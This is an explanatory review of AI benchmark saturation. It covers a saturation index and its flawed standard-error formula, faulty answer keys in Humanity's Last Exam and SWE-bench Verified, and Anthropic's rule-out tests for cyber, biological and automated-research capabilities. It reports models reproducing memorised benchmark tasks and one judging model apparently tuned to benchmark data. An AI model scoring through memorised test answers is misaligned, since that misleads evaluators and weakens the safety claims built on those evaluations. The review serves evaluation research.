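Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, in which the top models are statistically tied near the ceiling, from stagnation, in which they bunch together well below it. A saturated benchmark needs harder items, but stagnation can end when developers find a better way to build models. The paper's example of this is the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

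The two are hard to tell apart because nobody knows exactly where the ceiling is. If it is the highest score so far, five models tied for the lead are always close to it, and if it is 100%, models may never reach it on a benchmark with faulty answer keys.

Akhtar and colleagues' index avoids this problem by measuring only how close together the top scores are. LiveBench, a regularly updated set of questions, gets 0.99 out of 1 on the index even though the best models score only about 79% on it. The researchers say this suggests stagnation, but they still place LiveBench in their highest category of saturation. Their count of saturated benchmarks therefore includes some that may be stagnant.

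### How the index works

The index, S, compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's score, s₅, on a benchmark of n items:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is a kind of standard error, so R is the gap between the two models relative to the noise. S is 1 when the gap is zero. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very low if S is below 0.01, low from 0.01 to 0.3, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, high from 0.7 to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or above.

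The SE formula is unusual because it divides by √n, where an ordinary standard error would divide by n. Suppose the best model scores 0.95 on 400 items and the fifth scores 0.90. Dividing by √400, or 20, gives an SE of 0.083. R is then 0.60 and S is about 0.70, on the border between moderate and high saturation. Dividing by 400 gives an SE of 0.0185. The gap is then 2.7 standard errors, which is statistically significant by the usual test, and S is about 0.0007, which is very low saturation.

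The categories can rate a benchmark's saturation as low even when the two models being compared are statistically indistinguishable, which is part of the definition of saturation. By convention, a gap is significant once it exceeds 1.96 ordinary standard errors. Setting R to 1.96 gives an S of about 0.02, which counts as low saturation, and a slightly smaller gap would also count as low despite not being significant. Even with five equally good models, a benchmark would usually look unsaturated, because chance alone would put the first about 1.6 standard errors above the fifth on average, which gives an S of about 0.07.

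Using √n partly offsets these strict categories, but the adjustment grows with the number of items. With 100 items, a benchmark counts as highly saturated if the gap is below about 1.9 ordinary standard errors, which is close to the usual test. With 10,000 items, the threshold is about 6 standard errors, so the index can classify a benchmark as saturated even when its top models clearly differ.

The table recalculates five of the published examples with the ordinary standard error.

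| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Published S | Category | Gap in ordinary standard errors | S using n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | Very high | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | Very high | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | High | 2.9 | Below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | Moderate | 4.2 | Below 0.001 |
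| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | Low | 8.7 | Below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, falls in the high-saturation category of the index S, even though its first- and fifth-ranked models differ by 2.9 standard errors. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, the top models are statistically indistinguishable, but S would be low if the formula used n.

It is reasonable to allow for more error than the ordinary formula does, because items overlap and leaderboards differ in how they prompt models and score responses. But treating 400 items as 20 would make sense only if each question appeared in about 20 versions, and treating 10,000 as 100 would require about 100 versions of each.

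Akhtar and colleagues also tested how much their results depend on how they set up the index. The order of the benchmarks changed little, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92, but only 18% to 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore fairly good for ranking benchmarks by saturation but poor for counting how many are saturated.

### How common saturation is

With the standard settings, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 rated very high. Given the sensitivity results, this share, about half, depends a good deal on the cutoffs the researchers chose.

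Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share in the top two saturation categories was 42.9% for benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% for those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This trend wasn't statistically significant, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluation, treats it as only suggestive. However, age was one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the properties together.

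Benchmarks with more items were also less saturated. Part of this relationship comes from the formula itself. With top scores of 0.95 and 0.90, S falls from 0.83 (high saturation) for a benchmark of 100 items to 0.16 (low saturation) for one of 10,000. A larger benchmark has the advantage of measuring the gap more precisely, but the relationship doesn't show that models' scores are further apart on larger benchmarks.

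The combined analysis explained 88% of the variation in the index. This figure may be inflated because the number of items is used both to calculate the index and to predict it, and because a model with so many predictors can easily overfit a sample of only 60 benchmarks.

The other comparisons were mostly inconclusive:

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the test items | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
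| Answer format | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Items built from templates | 14 with, 46 without | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Language | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only more saturated, but 16 months older on average |
| Known quality problems | 40 with, 20 without | Those with problems more saturated, but about 21 months older on average |

Benchmarks written by experts resisted saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age. ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, still separated the top models after years of use. Akhtar and colleagues consider expert writing one of the more promising ways to make a benchmark last, but say age may still explain part of the difference.

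### Why older benchmarks might be more saturated

Akhtar and colleagues favor exposure as the explanation for saturation: developers keep testing on the same benchmark, adjust their models to do better on it, and gradually close the gaps between them. After accounting for a benchmark's age, however, they found no significant link between saturation and citations or appearances in developers' reports, even though exposure should be greater for popular benchmarks, which more people try to improve on.

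General progress could produce the same trend without any exposure. A test written in 2019 was designed for that year's models, and today's more capable models will do well on it even if their developers have never looked at it. Age could also explain the link between quality problems and saturation, because people have had longer to find and report faulty items in old benchmarks.

A snapshot of 60 benchmarks can't show whether saturation comes from exposure of the test items or from general progress in models. Researchers could help separate the two by writing two equivalent tests, publishing only one, and tracking scores on both for several years. If the public test saturated sooner, exposure would be the likely cause. If both saturated at the same rate, general progress would be enough to explain it. Akhtar and colleagues call for studies over time that compare different patterns of exposure.

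### Private test sets

The evidence on private test sets is weaker than some descriptions of the finding suggest, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Akhtar and colleagues wrote in the first version of their abstract that hiding test data has no protective effect, and their conference slides list private test sets among the myths that the study debunks.

Even if none of those four had been saturated, a simple count wouldn't have shown a significant difference. With 29 of 60 benchmarks saturated, four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The researchers compared index values, which is more sensitive than counting, but with so few cases they could still have missed a large protective effect. Their advice not to rely on secrecy alone is sounder, because models can improve until a test is too easy for them without having seen it.

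Test items are also kept secret to stop models from memorising the answers. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, cites GSM1k, a private remake of a public arithmetic test. Several families of models scored up to 13% lower on the private version. If only some models have memorised a public test, their inflated scores can widen the gaps between models. A private test might then measure the models more accurately even though it shows smaller gaps.

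*NitiBench+* divides its 1,670 items into three parts. It holds back 500 items for testing, releases 498 for developers to practise on, and reserves 672 to replace the test items if they leak.

However, a simple comparison of public and private scores can mislead. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public items and 112 private ones. The 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public items, the opposite of what memorisation would produce. *AusClinBench* says that this comparison isn't a test of contamination. The public items may be harder, which could hide some memorisation.

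SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, has a similar problem. Its private set contains 276 tasks from 18 startup codebases, according to Scale Labs. A model that does worse on these than on the public tasks may have memorised public code, or commercial code may be harder for it.

### When a high score means the task is done

Akhtar and colleagues don't treat saturation as a fault in itself. On a well-designed benchmark that tests a clearly defined skill, the best models may all score near the maximum because they have mastered that skill. On MATH-500, the best model in the study's data got 4 of the 500 problems wrong and the fifth-best got 9. The test can't rank models that solve almost every problem, but it would be odd to call it a failure for that reason.

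A high index can mean that models have mastered a benchmark or that the test is too small or too noisy, so readers also need to look at the scores. MATH-500 and LiveBench both have an index above 0.9, but scores are close to 100% only on MATH-500. On LiveBench, the models still get about a fifth of the questions wrong.

In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) used the same index to look for this pattern across types of task. The most saturated mathematics benchmarks had nearly perfect top scores. Two question-answering benchmarks, Natural Questions and QuAC, were highly saturated even though their top scores were well below the maximum. The same was true of most of the seven writing benchmarks that Majumdar added.

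According to Majumdar, some tasks have a limit on reliability because the prompt doesn't fully determine the right answer. The prompt could supply some of the missing information, such as which of two people with the same name a question is about. The rest is a matter of taste, as when judges disagree about which story is better. On this account, making a model bigger would not be enough to get past the limit.

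The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Wrong answer keys also hold scores down. For example, OpenAI found that some tests in SWE-bench Verified, an earlier set of programming tasks, rejected correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that many leaderboards omit newer models, so scores on an old benchmark can appear stuck because people have stopped running it.

Leaderboards can change quickly. OpenAI reports that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro in eight months. A saturation rating from the start of that period would have been of little use by the end. Akhtar and colleagues raise this as a problem for regulators, who may write a fixed list of benchmarks into their procedures and be unable to revise it that quickly. They suggest reporting how close together the top models' scores are, along with the best score.

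### What total scores hide

A leaderboard doesn't show which items each model failed. In the example with 400 items, the best model fails 20 items and the fifth fails 40. If the best model's 20 failures are all among the fifth model's 40, the two models differ on 20 items, the best model passes all of them, and the gap is 4.6 standard errors. If their failures don't overlap, the models differ on 60 items, of which the best model passes 40 and the fifth passes 20, and the gap is 2.6 standard errors. Akhtar and colleagues' formula gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the totals.

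Zhou and colleagues worked with individual items in *Lost in Benchmarks?* They collected results from 12 models on 41,871 items in 11 benchmarks, most of which are also in the 60-benchmark study. Eight of the models were fairly strong for their time, such as DeepSeek-V3, and four were much weaker. Their version of IRT gives each item four parameters:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The two new parameters are c, the chance that even a very weak model passes, and d, the highest chance of passing that any model can reach. Zhou and colleagues call d "feasibility" and read a low value as a sign of a vague or faulty question.

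Few items had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest models had abilities above 3.0. This suggests that the top models scored nearly the same because there were too few hard items rather than because they were equally able, which a leaderboard alone couldn't show.

Zhou and colleagues then chose small sets of items and compared the resulting model rankings with those from two public sites where people vote for the better response. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The results below are for strong models only.

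| Items used | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| All 41,871 | 0.24 | 13 |
| 1,000 at random | 0.24 | 13 |
| 1,000 with the highest Fisher information | 0.90 | 20 |

(The pair counts follow from the values of τ, which fit a comparison of seven models.)

Thirteen pairs out of 21 is hardly better than guessing, whereas a random order of seven models would get at least 20 right only about once in 720 tries. The result still needs testing on new models, because Zhou and colleagues estimated the items' parameters from the same models they then ranked. Voters' preferences may also reflect a response's style as much as its accuracy.

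Choosing the 400 items with the highest discrimination was useless for telling strong models apart. Those items separated strong models from weak ones so sharply that the strong models' scores on them had a variance of 0.0000.

### When a hard item looks impossible

Newer models' scores reveal a serious weakness in the difficulty estimates. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an estimated average feasibility of 0.64. If that were right, no model's expected score could exceed 64%, but the 60-benchmark study lists a score of 87.7% for Grok 4.

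The mistake probably arises because the fit can attribute strong models' failures on an item either to high difficulty or to low feasibility, which means that ability hardly helps. Only results from a stronger model could distinguish the two, and the cohort had none. If the fit treated many difficult items as infeasible, it also underestimated the difficulty of the hardest items, so part of the distance between them and the top models' abilities may be an artefact. With four parameters per item and only 12 models, the fit had just three responses for each item parameter.

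Difficulty estimates can depend on which models pass an item as well as how many. *RIDE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, describes two questions that each had a pass rate of 37.14%. Four high-ability models solved the first and failed the second, so the second got a higher estimated difficulty (0.778 against 0.599). The second may well be harder, but a question that strong models fail and weaker ones pass could also have the wrong answer key. Someone would have to read the question to find out.

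*Lost in Benchmarks?* mainly examines whether items are hard enough, while *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* looks for ranges of difficulty that no items cover. The second paper estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks, rescaled each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, and measured the longest stretch with no items. In eight benchmarks, that stretch covered at least a tenth of the range. HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items, had an empty stretch of 0.165, whereas evenly spaced items would be about 0.006 apart.

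The paper proves that if a model improves only on items in a range of difficulty that the benchmark's items don't cover, the benchmark may not detect the improvement, no matter how many times the test is repeated. It's less clear how often this happens. The paper's difficulty estimates come from a one-parameter model, in which any rise in ability improves the chance of passing each item, including those on either side of the gap. The gain would be undetectable only if the model improved in a way that this formula rules out.

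To fill the gaps, the researchers had a language model rewrite existing items until their estimated difficulty was close to a target, and people then checked the results. Adding three items to each of eight benchmarks reduced the combined length of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%. This makes measurement finer within a benchmark's existing range, but it doesn't help rank models that can already solve the hardest items.

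## Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and items that no model passed

To rank the strongest models, a benchmark needs items that some of them still fail. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in mathematics, science and the humanities, looked for such items by testing every new question on then-current models and keeping only the ones they got wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, failures became rarer as models improved, and OpenAI later re-examined the tasks that models still failed. On both benchmarks, a large share of the items that models kept failing were faulty.

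### Keeping the questions that models fail

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) kept a short-answer question only if every model they tried got it wrong. They allowed one model to get a multiple-choice question right, since it could have guessed.

This filter was bound to push the first scores close to zero. A model used in the filter had already failed almost every remaining question once, so it could pass some of them later mainly because models don't always give the same answer twice. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that the highest score at launch was 8.3%, by OpenAI's o1. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, so a model that guessed one in five of those correctly and failed everything else would score about 5%.

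The filter also makes early comparisons unfair. It removes questions that the filtering models can answer but keeps those that only other models can answer, so a model that wasn't used for filtering has an advantage over an equally good one that was.

Questions with wrong answer keys survive the filter easily, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail it. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong or ambiguous key. The models fail all 50, plus 10% of the 950 sound questions. The filter keeps 145 questions, and 34% of them are faulty, up from 5%. In general, if a fraction q of submissions is faulty and the models fail a fraction f of the sound ones, then

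faulty share after filtering = q / (q + (1 − q)f)

If the models fail 30% of the sound questions, the faulty share is only 15%. As models improve, they fail fewer sound questions, so the same filter leaves a larger share of faulty ones.

Careful human review could undo this, but Phan and colleagues didn't expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes, and many expert-level questions probably take longer to verify.

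### Scores since release

The best scores rose quickly. Live Science reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 48.4% as of February 12, 2026. On Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of independent leaderboards, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 later reached 55.5% and 54.9%, respectively. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 1.4 points on 2,500 questions, so the leaderboard can't show which of those two models is better. A tie so far below 100% suggests stagnation rather than saturation only if 100% is achievable. Live Science also reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with the audits in which experts disagreed with the answer key on more than 10% of questions.

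### Audits of the answer key

Phan and colleagues ran their own audits of Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the AI company FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published research. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics reasoning, checked its questions before using them. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists examine every text-only physics question that the model GPT-5.6-Sol failed on every attempt.

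| Audit | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Samples from the benchmark | Experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health |
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology | About 29% of answers wrong or misleading |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 in physics | 16 answers incorrect or physically impossible |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 668 sound as released, 1,143 revised, 689 undecided |
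| Ansari and colleagues | 98 in physics that one model always failed | 86 faulty questions or answers, 4 grading errors, 8 model errors |

These rates differ partly because the auditors counted different faults. The 1,143 revised questions include some where only the worked solution was wrong, which doesn't affect a model's score. Ansari and colleagues counted a question as faulty if it left out a necessary assumption, while the 16 questions in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* had wrong answers. That study also found other questions with several defensible answers. One about metal fatigue required a maximum number of load cycles. One million and ten million are both standard choices, but the answer key accepted only the result for ten million.

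The 86 faults in 98 questions can't be extrapolated to the rest of HLE, because faults are more common in questions that a strong model always fails. They amount to 43% of all 202 physics questions in the study, and the 104 unaudited questions could contain more. It seems safe to say that at least 15% of HLE's answers are disputed, and that the share is much higher if ambiguous questions count.

After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Nearly all of this increase comes from the shorter list. If the model had passed the same number of questions as before, removing 86 failures would have raised its score to 82%. The new score therefore depends heavily on the judgment of the auditors, who could see the model's responses and may have been more willing to accept its answers as a result. Because the auditors checked only the questions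 the model failed, they also left in any question where its answer matched an incorrect answer key.

The team's results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the theory of solids and liquids, are stronger evidence because the experts repaired faulty questions instead of removing them, and kept 49 of the 50 questions. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Zhai and colleagues' corrections changed HLE scores much more than rankings. The seven models in their main results gained between 8 and 11.5 points on the text-only questions, but their order stayed the same, except that two tied models separated. Faulty questions that almost every model fails lower all the scores by similar amounts. Some gaps shrank, and GPT-5.2's deficit to Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 5.6 points to 3.5. Models also proposed some of the corrections, so a few of the new answers may be ones that models tend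 to give whether or not they are right.

### Where HLE is most precise

In a Stanford course project, *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson fitted the 2PL to 29 models' answers to 428 text-only multiple-choice questions. They had started with 513 questions and dropped the 85 that all 29 models got wrong.

The test was most precise at an ability of −0.35. The middle 80% of the models had abilities between −1.14 and −0.26, and precision dropped sharply above 0, where the strongest models were. The organisers had chosen the questions to defeat the best models of their time, but in this newer cohort the questions separated average models better than leading ones.

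The exact position of the peak is uncertain. Models answered only 17% of the questions correctly on average, so many of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, which the 2PL model doesn't account for. The researchers also excluded eight models with too many missing answers, and these were disproportionately reasoning models.

HLE's subject areas didn't seem to measure different abilities. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the main variation in how models answered the questions. In the four subjects with enough questions to analyse, models' ability in each subject correlated with their overall ability at 0.81 to 0.87. Sharma and colleagues conclude that HLE measures one general reasoning ability and that separate subject rankings aren't justified.

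Their omega of 0.998 out of 1 is weak support for this. Omega estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from a single general trait, but they calculated it from a statistical model with only one trait. The formula gives a value close to 1 for almost any long test. For 428 items with a discrimination of just 0.3, it gives 0.97. Guessing could also hide real differences between subjects, since lucky guesses on chemistry questions are unrelated to each other.

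### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before the fix. The model has to change the code to fix the problem. It passes only if its code passes all of the hidden tests, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by cleaning up an older benchmark. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI later stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

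It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and a second team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

| Fault | Share of audited tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
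| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Another task's description covers only one of the three bugs that its tests cover.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the improvement in the previous six months.

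Training exposure could explain some of these successes. In one task, the tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had added a parameter with that name.

To look for exposure more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, trying to get them to reveal details they could know only if they had seen the task before. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some tasks. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen in training, but it doesn't give the number of tasks, so it's hard to say how much exposure raised the scores. A faulty task can therefore separate models quite well by what they have seen rather than by how well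 they program.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the older SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but still runs 484 of the benchmark's tasks.

### How broken items create a false ceiling

Suppose four models of increasing ability take a benchmark of 1,000 items, 50 of which (5%) have wrong answer keys that no model matches.

| Pass rate on the 950 sound items | Score on the benchmark | Total failures | Share of failures from broken items |
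|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.0% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 69 | 72% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 50 | 100% |

The last model has no real failures left to fix, but on a graph of these scores, progress would seem to slow down and stop at 95%. Every later model would fail the same 50 items, so those items would seem to require a skill that language models lack.

The last column also helps explain why audits of failed items find so many faults. Only 5% of this benchmark's items are broken, but an audit of the items the third model failed would find that 72% are broken. OpenAI and Ansari and colleagues both audited items that strong models failed, so the full benchmarks could have much lower rates of broken items than the 59% and 88% they found.

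A model can score above the ceiling set by the sound items, because it can match a wrong reference answer by chance or by having seen it. Such a score is a reason to suspect memorisation.

### Telling a hard item from a broken one

If some models pass an item, knowing which ones helps distinguish a hard item from one with a wrong answer key. The models that pass a hard item are probably the strongest. An item with a wrong key often has negative discrimination, meaning that a model's chance of passing falls as its ability rises, because the strongest models agree on the right answer and are marked wrong.

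Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, turned this pattern into a test. They used the four-parameter model described earlier, in which c is the chance that a very weak model passes and d is the chance that a very strong one does. They fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. In the second case, the formula becomes

P = c / (1 + exp(a(θ − b)))

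so stronger models are less likely to pass. The better this version fits compared with the first, the more suspicious the item is.

The method was tested on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using 114 models. Of the 200 items it ranked as most suspicious, 95% had wrong labels. Choosing the 200 items with the lowest 2PL discrimination gave only 72.5%, since an item can separate models poorly for other reasons. Checking how often the ten best models disagreed with the answer key gave 91.5%, so a team could get most of the benefit without fitting a statistical model.

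However, GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong, based on the judgments of several strong models, so a mistake that strong models share could count as an error in the answer key. Land and Bikel assumed that every key for the science questions of GPQA Diamond was right because checking them takes an expert. The method is therefore least proven on questions like those in HLE.

The same analysis can reveal models with suspicious results. One model, trained to judge the quality of responses, matched the apparently wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that it may have been trained on the benchmark's data or tuned too closely to it.

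None of this works when every model fails an item, because the results are the same whether the item is hard or broken. The models' answers are more useful. If 29 models each had an independent one-in-five chance of guessing a multiple-choice question correctly, they would all fail it only 0.15% of the time, which is fewer than one question in a set of 513. Sharma and colleagues found 85. On many of these, the models must have favored the same wrong answers or agreed on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

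*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used a simple version of this check on 73 multiple-choice exam questions. Researchers reviewed every question that at most one model got right. Two had wrong answer keys. The others were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model couldn't see.

Repeated attempts can show that an item is passable. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem fails four attempts in a row 81% of the time, but fails 64 in a row only 4% of the time. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, that doesn't prove the answer key is wrong. On one sound HLE question, which asked for the sum of three numbers, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts, but each time added their reciprocals instead.

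Sometimes the scoring software is wrong even though the item is sound. Ansari and colleagues found that the software for PHYBench, another physics benchmark, gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key was the equivalent √6P/18. Such errors accounted for 40 of the 56 PHYBench failures they audited. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3%. It scored 82.6% on 56 of the 70 problems when the researchers used their own answers and grading, before they had repaired any questions.

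The most direct check is to have experts solve the item again, preferably before they see the answer key or any model's answer. This is slow and doesn't always settle whether the item is valid. Zhai and colleagues used two outside teams of experts, a panel to resolve disagreements and several models, and still couldn't determine the validity of 689 HLE questions.

Results from later models sometimes show, without extra work, that items no earlier model passed are possible to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems, so at most about 2% of those problems can be impossible to pass. This evidence is weaker for public items, as the 31 almost impossible SWE-bench tasks show, because a newer model may have seen the answer. Testing the model on a rewritten version with a different answer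 would help to rule that out.

Researchers often delete the items that no model passes. Sharma and colleagues did so, and *FUSE* (2026), which tests ways of choosing the best of several responses, used a 649-question version of HLE that excludes them. Deleting these items doesn't change the ranking of the current models, but it removes the hard items along with the broken ones, and the next generation of models may differ on those hard items.

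## Anthropic's tests for dangerous capabilities

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used rule-out tests to help decide how strictly to protect each new model. Failing one of these tests is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. By early 2026, Anthropic's models were passing most of the tests.

### What passing and failing show

A rule-out test usually measures an easier ability than the dangerous one. For example, to find out whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic gave models small, self-contained research tasks. A model that can't do those tasks can't do the job, but one that can might still fail at a week of loosely defined, changing work.

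In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report published with Claude Opus 4.6, a model that misses the target on a "rule-out" test counts as lacking the dangerous capability. A model that reaches the target doesn't count as having the capability, but the test can no longer rule it out. "Rule-in" tests, which set a higher target, provide evidence that a model has the capability, but the chief executive and another senior official make the final decision from all the evidence.

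A developer learns less from a pass as models without the dangerous skill pass the test more often. As a hypothetical example, suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has the skill. Models with the skill pass the test 95% of the time, and models without it pass 30% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it has the skill drops to 0.8%. If it passes, the chance rises to 26%, which justifies more testing but isn't proof. Now suppose models have improved in general, so that those without the skill pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the chance only from 10% to 10.5%.

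This makes a ceiling more serious here than on a leaderboard. Readers still know that the top models are all good if they tie on a leaderboard, but a developer loses the evidence for its safety claim if its model passes a rule-out test. A rule-out test also stops working sooner, because a model only has to reach the target score, not full marks. One of Anthropic's suites of research tasks had a target of 0.6. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, so the suite could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities, even though scores could still rise and a later model reached 0.65.

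A model's failure on a dangerous-capability test is reassuring only if the model lacks the skill. Anthropic therefore tests versions of its models without safety training, which are less likely to refuse, and often reports the best score from any version. Scores also depend on the software around the model. In a task to make code run faster, Anthropic considers a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with Anthropic's usual software and a 427-fold speed-up with experimental software.

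### How Claude Opus 4.6 used up the tests

Anthropic's main public test of cyber skills was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. A model passes a challenge by retrieving a hidden piece of text. On the 37 challenges that Anthropic ran, Opus 4.6 succeeded on 93% of single attempts, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. With 30 attempts per challenge, Opus 4.6 passed about 100% of the challenges. A test scored on the best of 30 attempts reaches its ceiling early, because a model with a 10% chance per attempt will succeed at least once 96% of the time.

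On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, Opus 4.6 passed 66% of the tasks on one attempt. Anthropic declared all its current cyber tests saturated and wrote that it could no longer use them to track progress. This was premature for CyberGym, because two months later Claude Mythos Preview scored 83% on it, against 67% for Opus 4.6, a gap of about 10 standard errors. But CyberGym was already useless for showing that a model lacks the skill, since Opus 4.6 succeeded two times out of three.

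Anthropic had formal thresholds for biological weapons and automated research, but not for cyber risk. The table shows some of the tests used for those two thresholds.

| Test | Result that would stop reassuring | Claude Opus 4.6 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six short computational biology tasks | Above a lower bound on each | Above it on all six | Yes |
| Virology protocols that experts write with the model's help | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 | No |
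| Suite of small research tasks | 0.6 | 0.612 | Yes |
| Speeding up a small language model's training | 4 times | 34 times | Yes |
| Writing a compiler for a new programming language | 90% of complex tests | 65.8% | No |
| Hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified | More than 22.5 of 45 | 21.2 | No |

The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because broken items in a rule-out test make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found serious faults in at least 16% of the full benchmark's tasks. If just three of Anthropic's 45 tasks were impossible, the model would have solved 21.2 of the remaining 42, which is more than half.

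In biology, Anthropic wrote that its automated tests for the higher threshold no longer gave a meaningful signal, so it relied mainly on experts and on trials with human participants. These trials are noisy. Biologists averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Opus 4.5, so the newer model looked less capable, perhaps partly because the Opus 4.6 group had three days to finish and the Opus 4.5 group had four.

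Anthropic had also changed this trial's threshold for an important warning sign from fewer than 4.5 critical failures to fewer than 1.8, after more analysis and discussion with experts. Biologists using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old threshold. The new one is defensible, since a single critical failure is enough to ruin the whole procedure. But changing a threshold makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether a model passed because of its performance or because the test changed.

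### A survey of 16 people

The threshold for automated research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. With most of its automated tests saturated, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The survey asked whether three months of better tools and software could make Opus 4.6 a replacement for such a researcher.

Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave the more alarming answers. It concluded that they had an easier or different threshold in mind, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic called this case for ruling out the capability more tenuous than for any earlier model.

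Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also relied mainly on the survey for its claim that the chance of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had access to the survey questions when it examined that claim. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) accepts the conclusion but finds the evidence for it inadequate.

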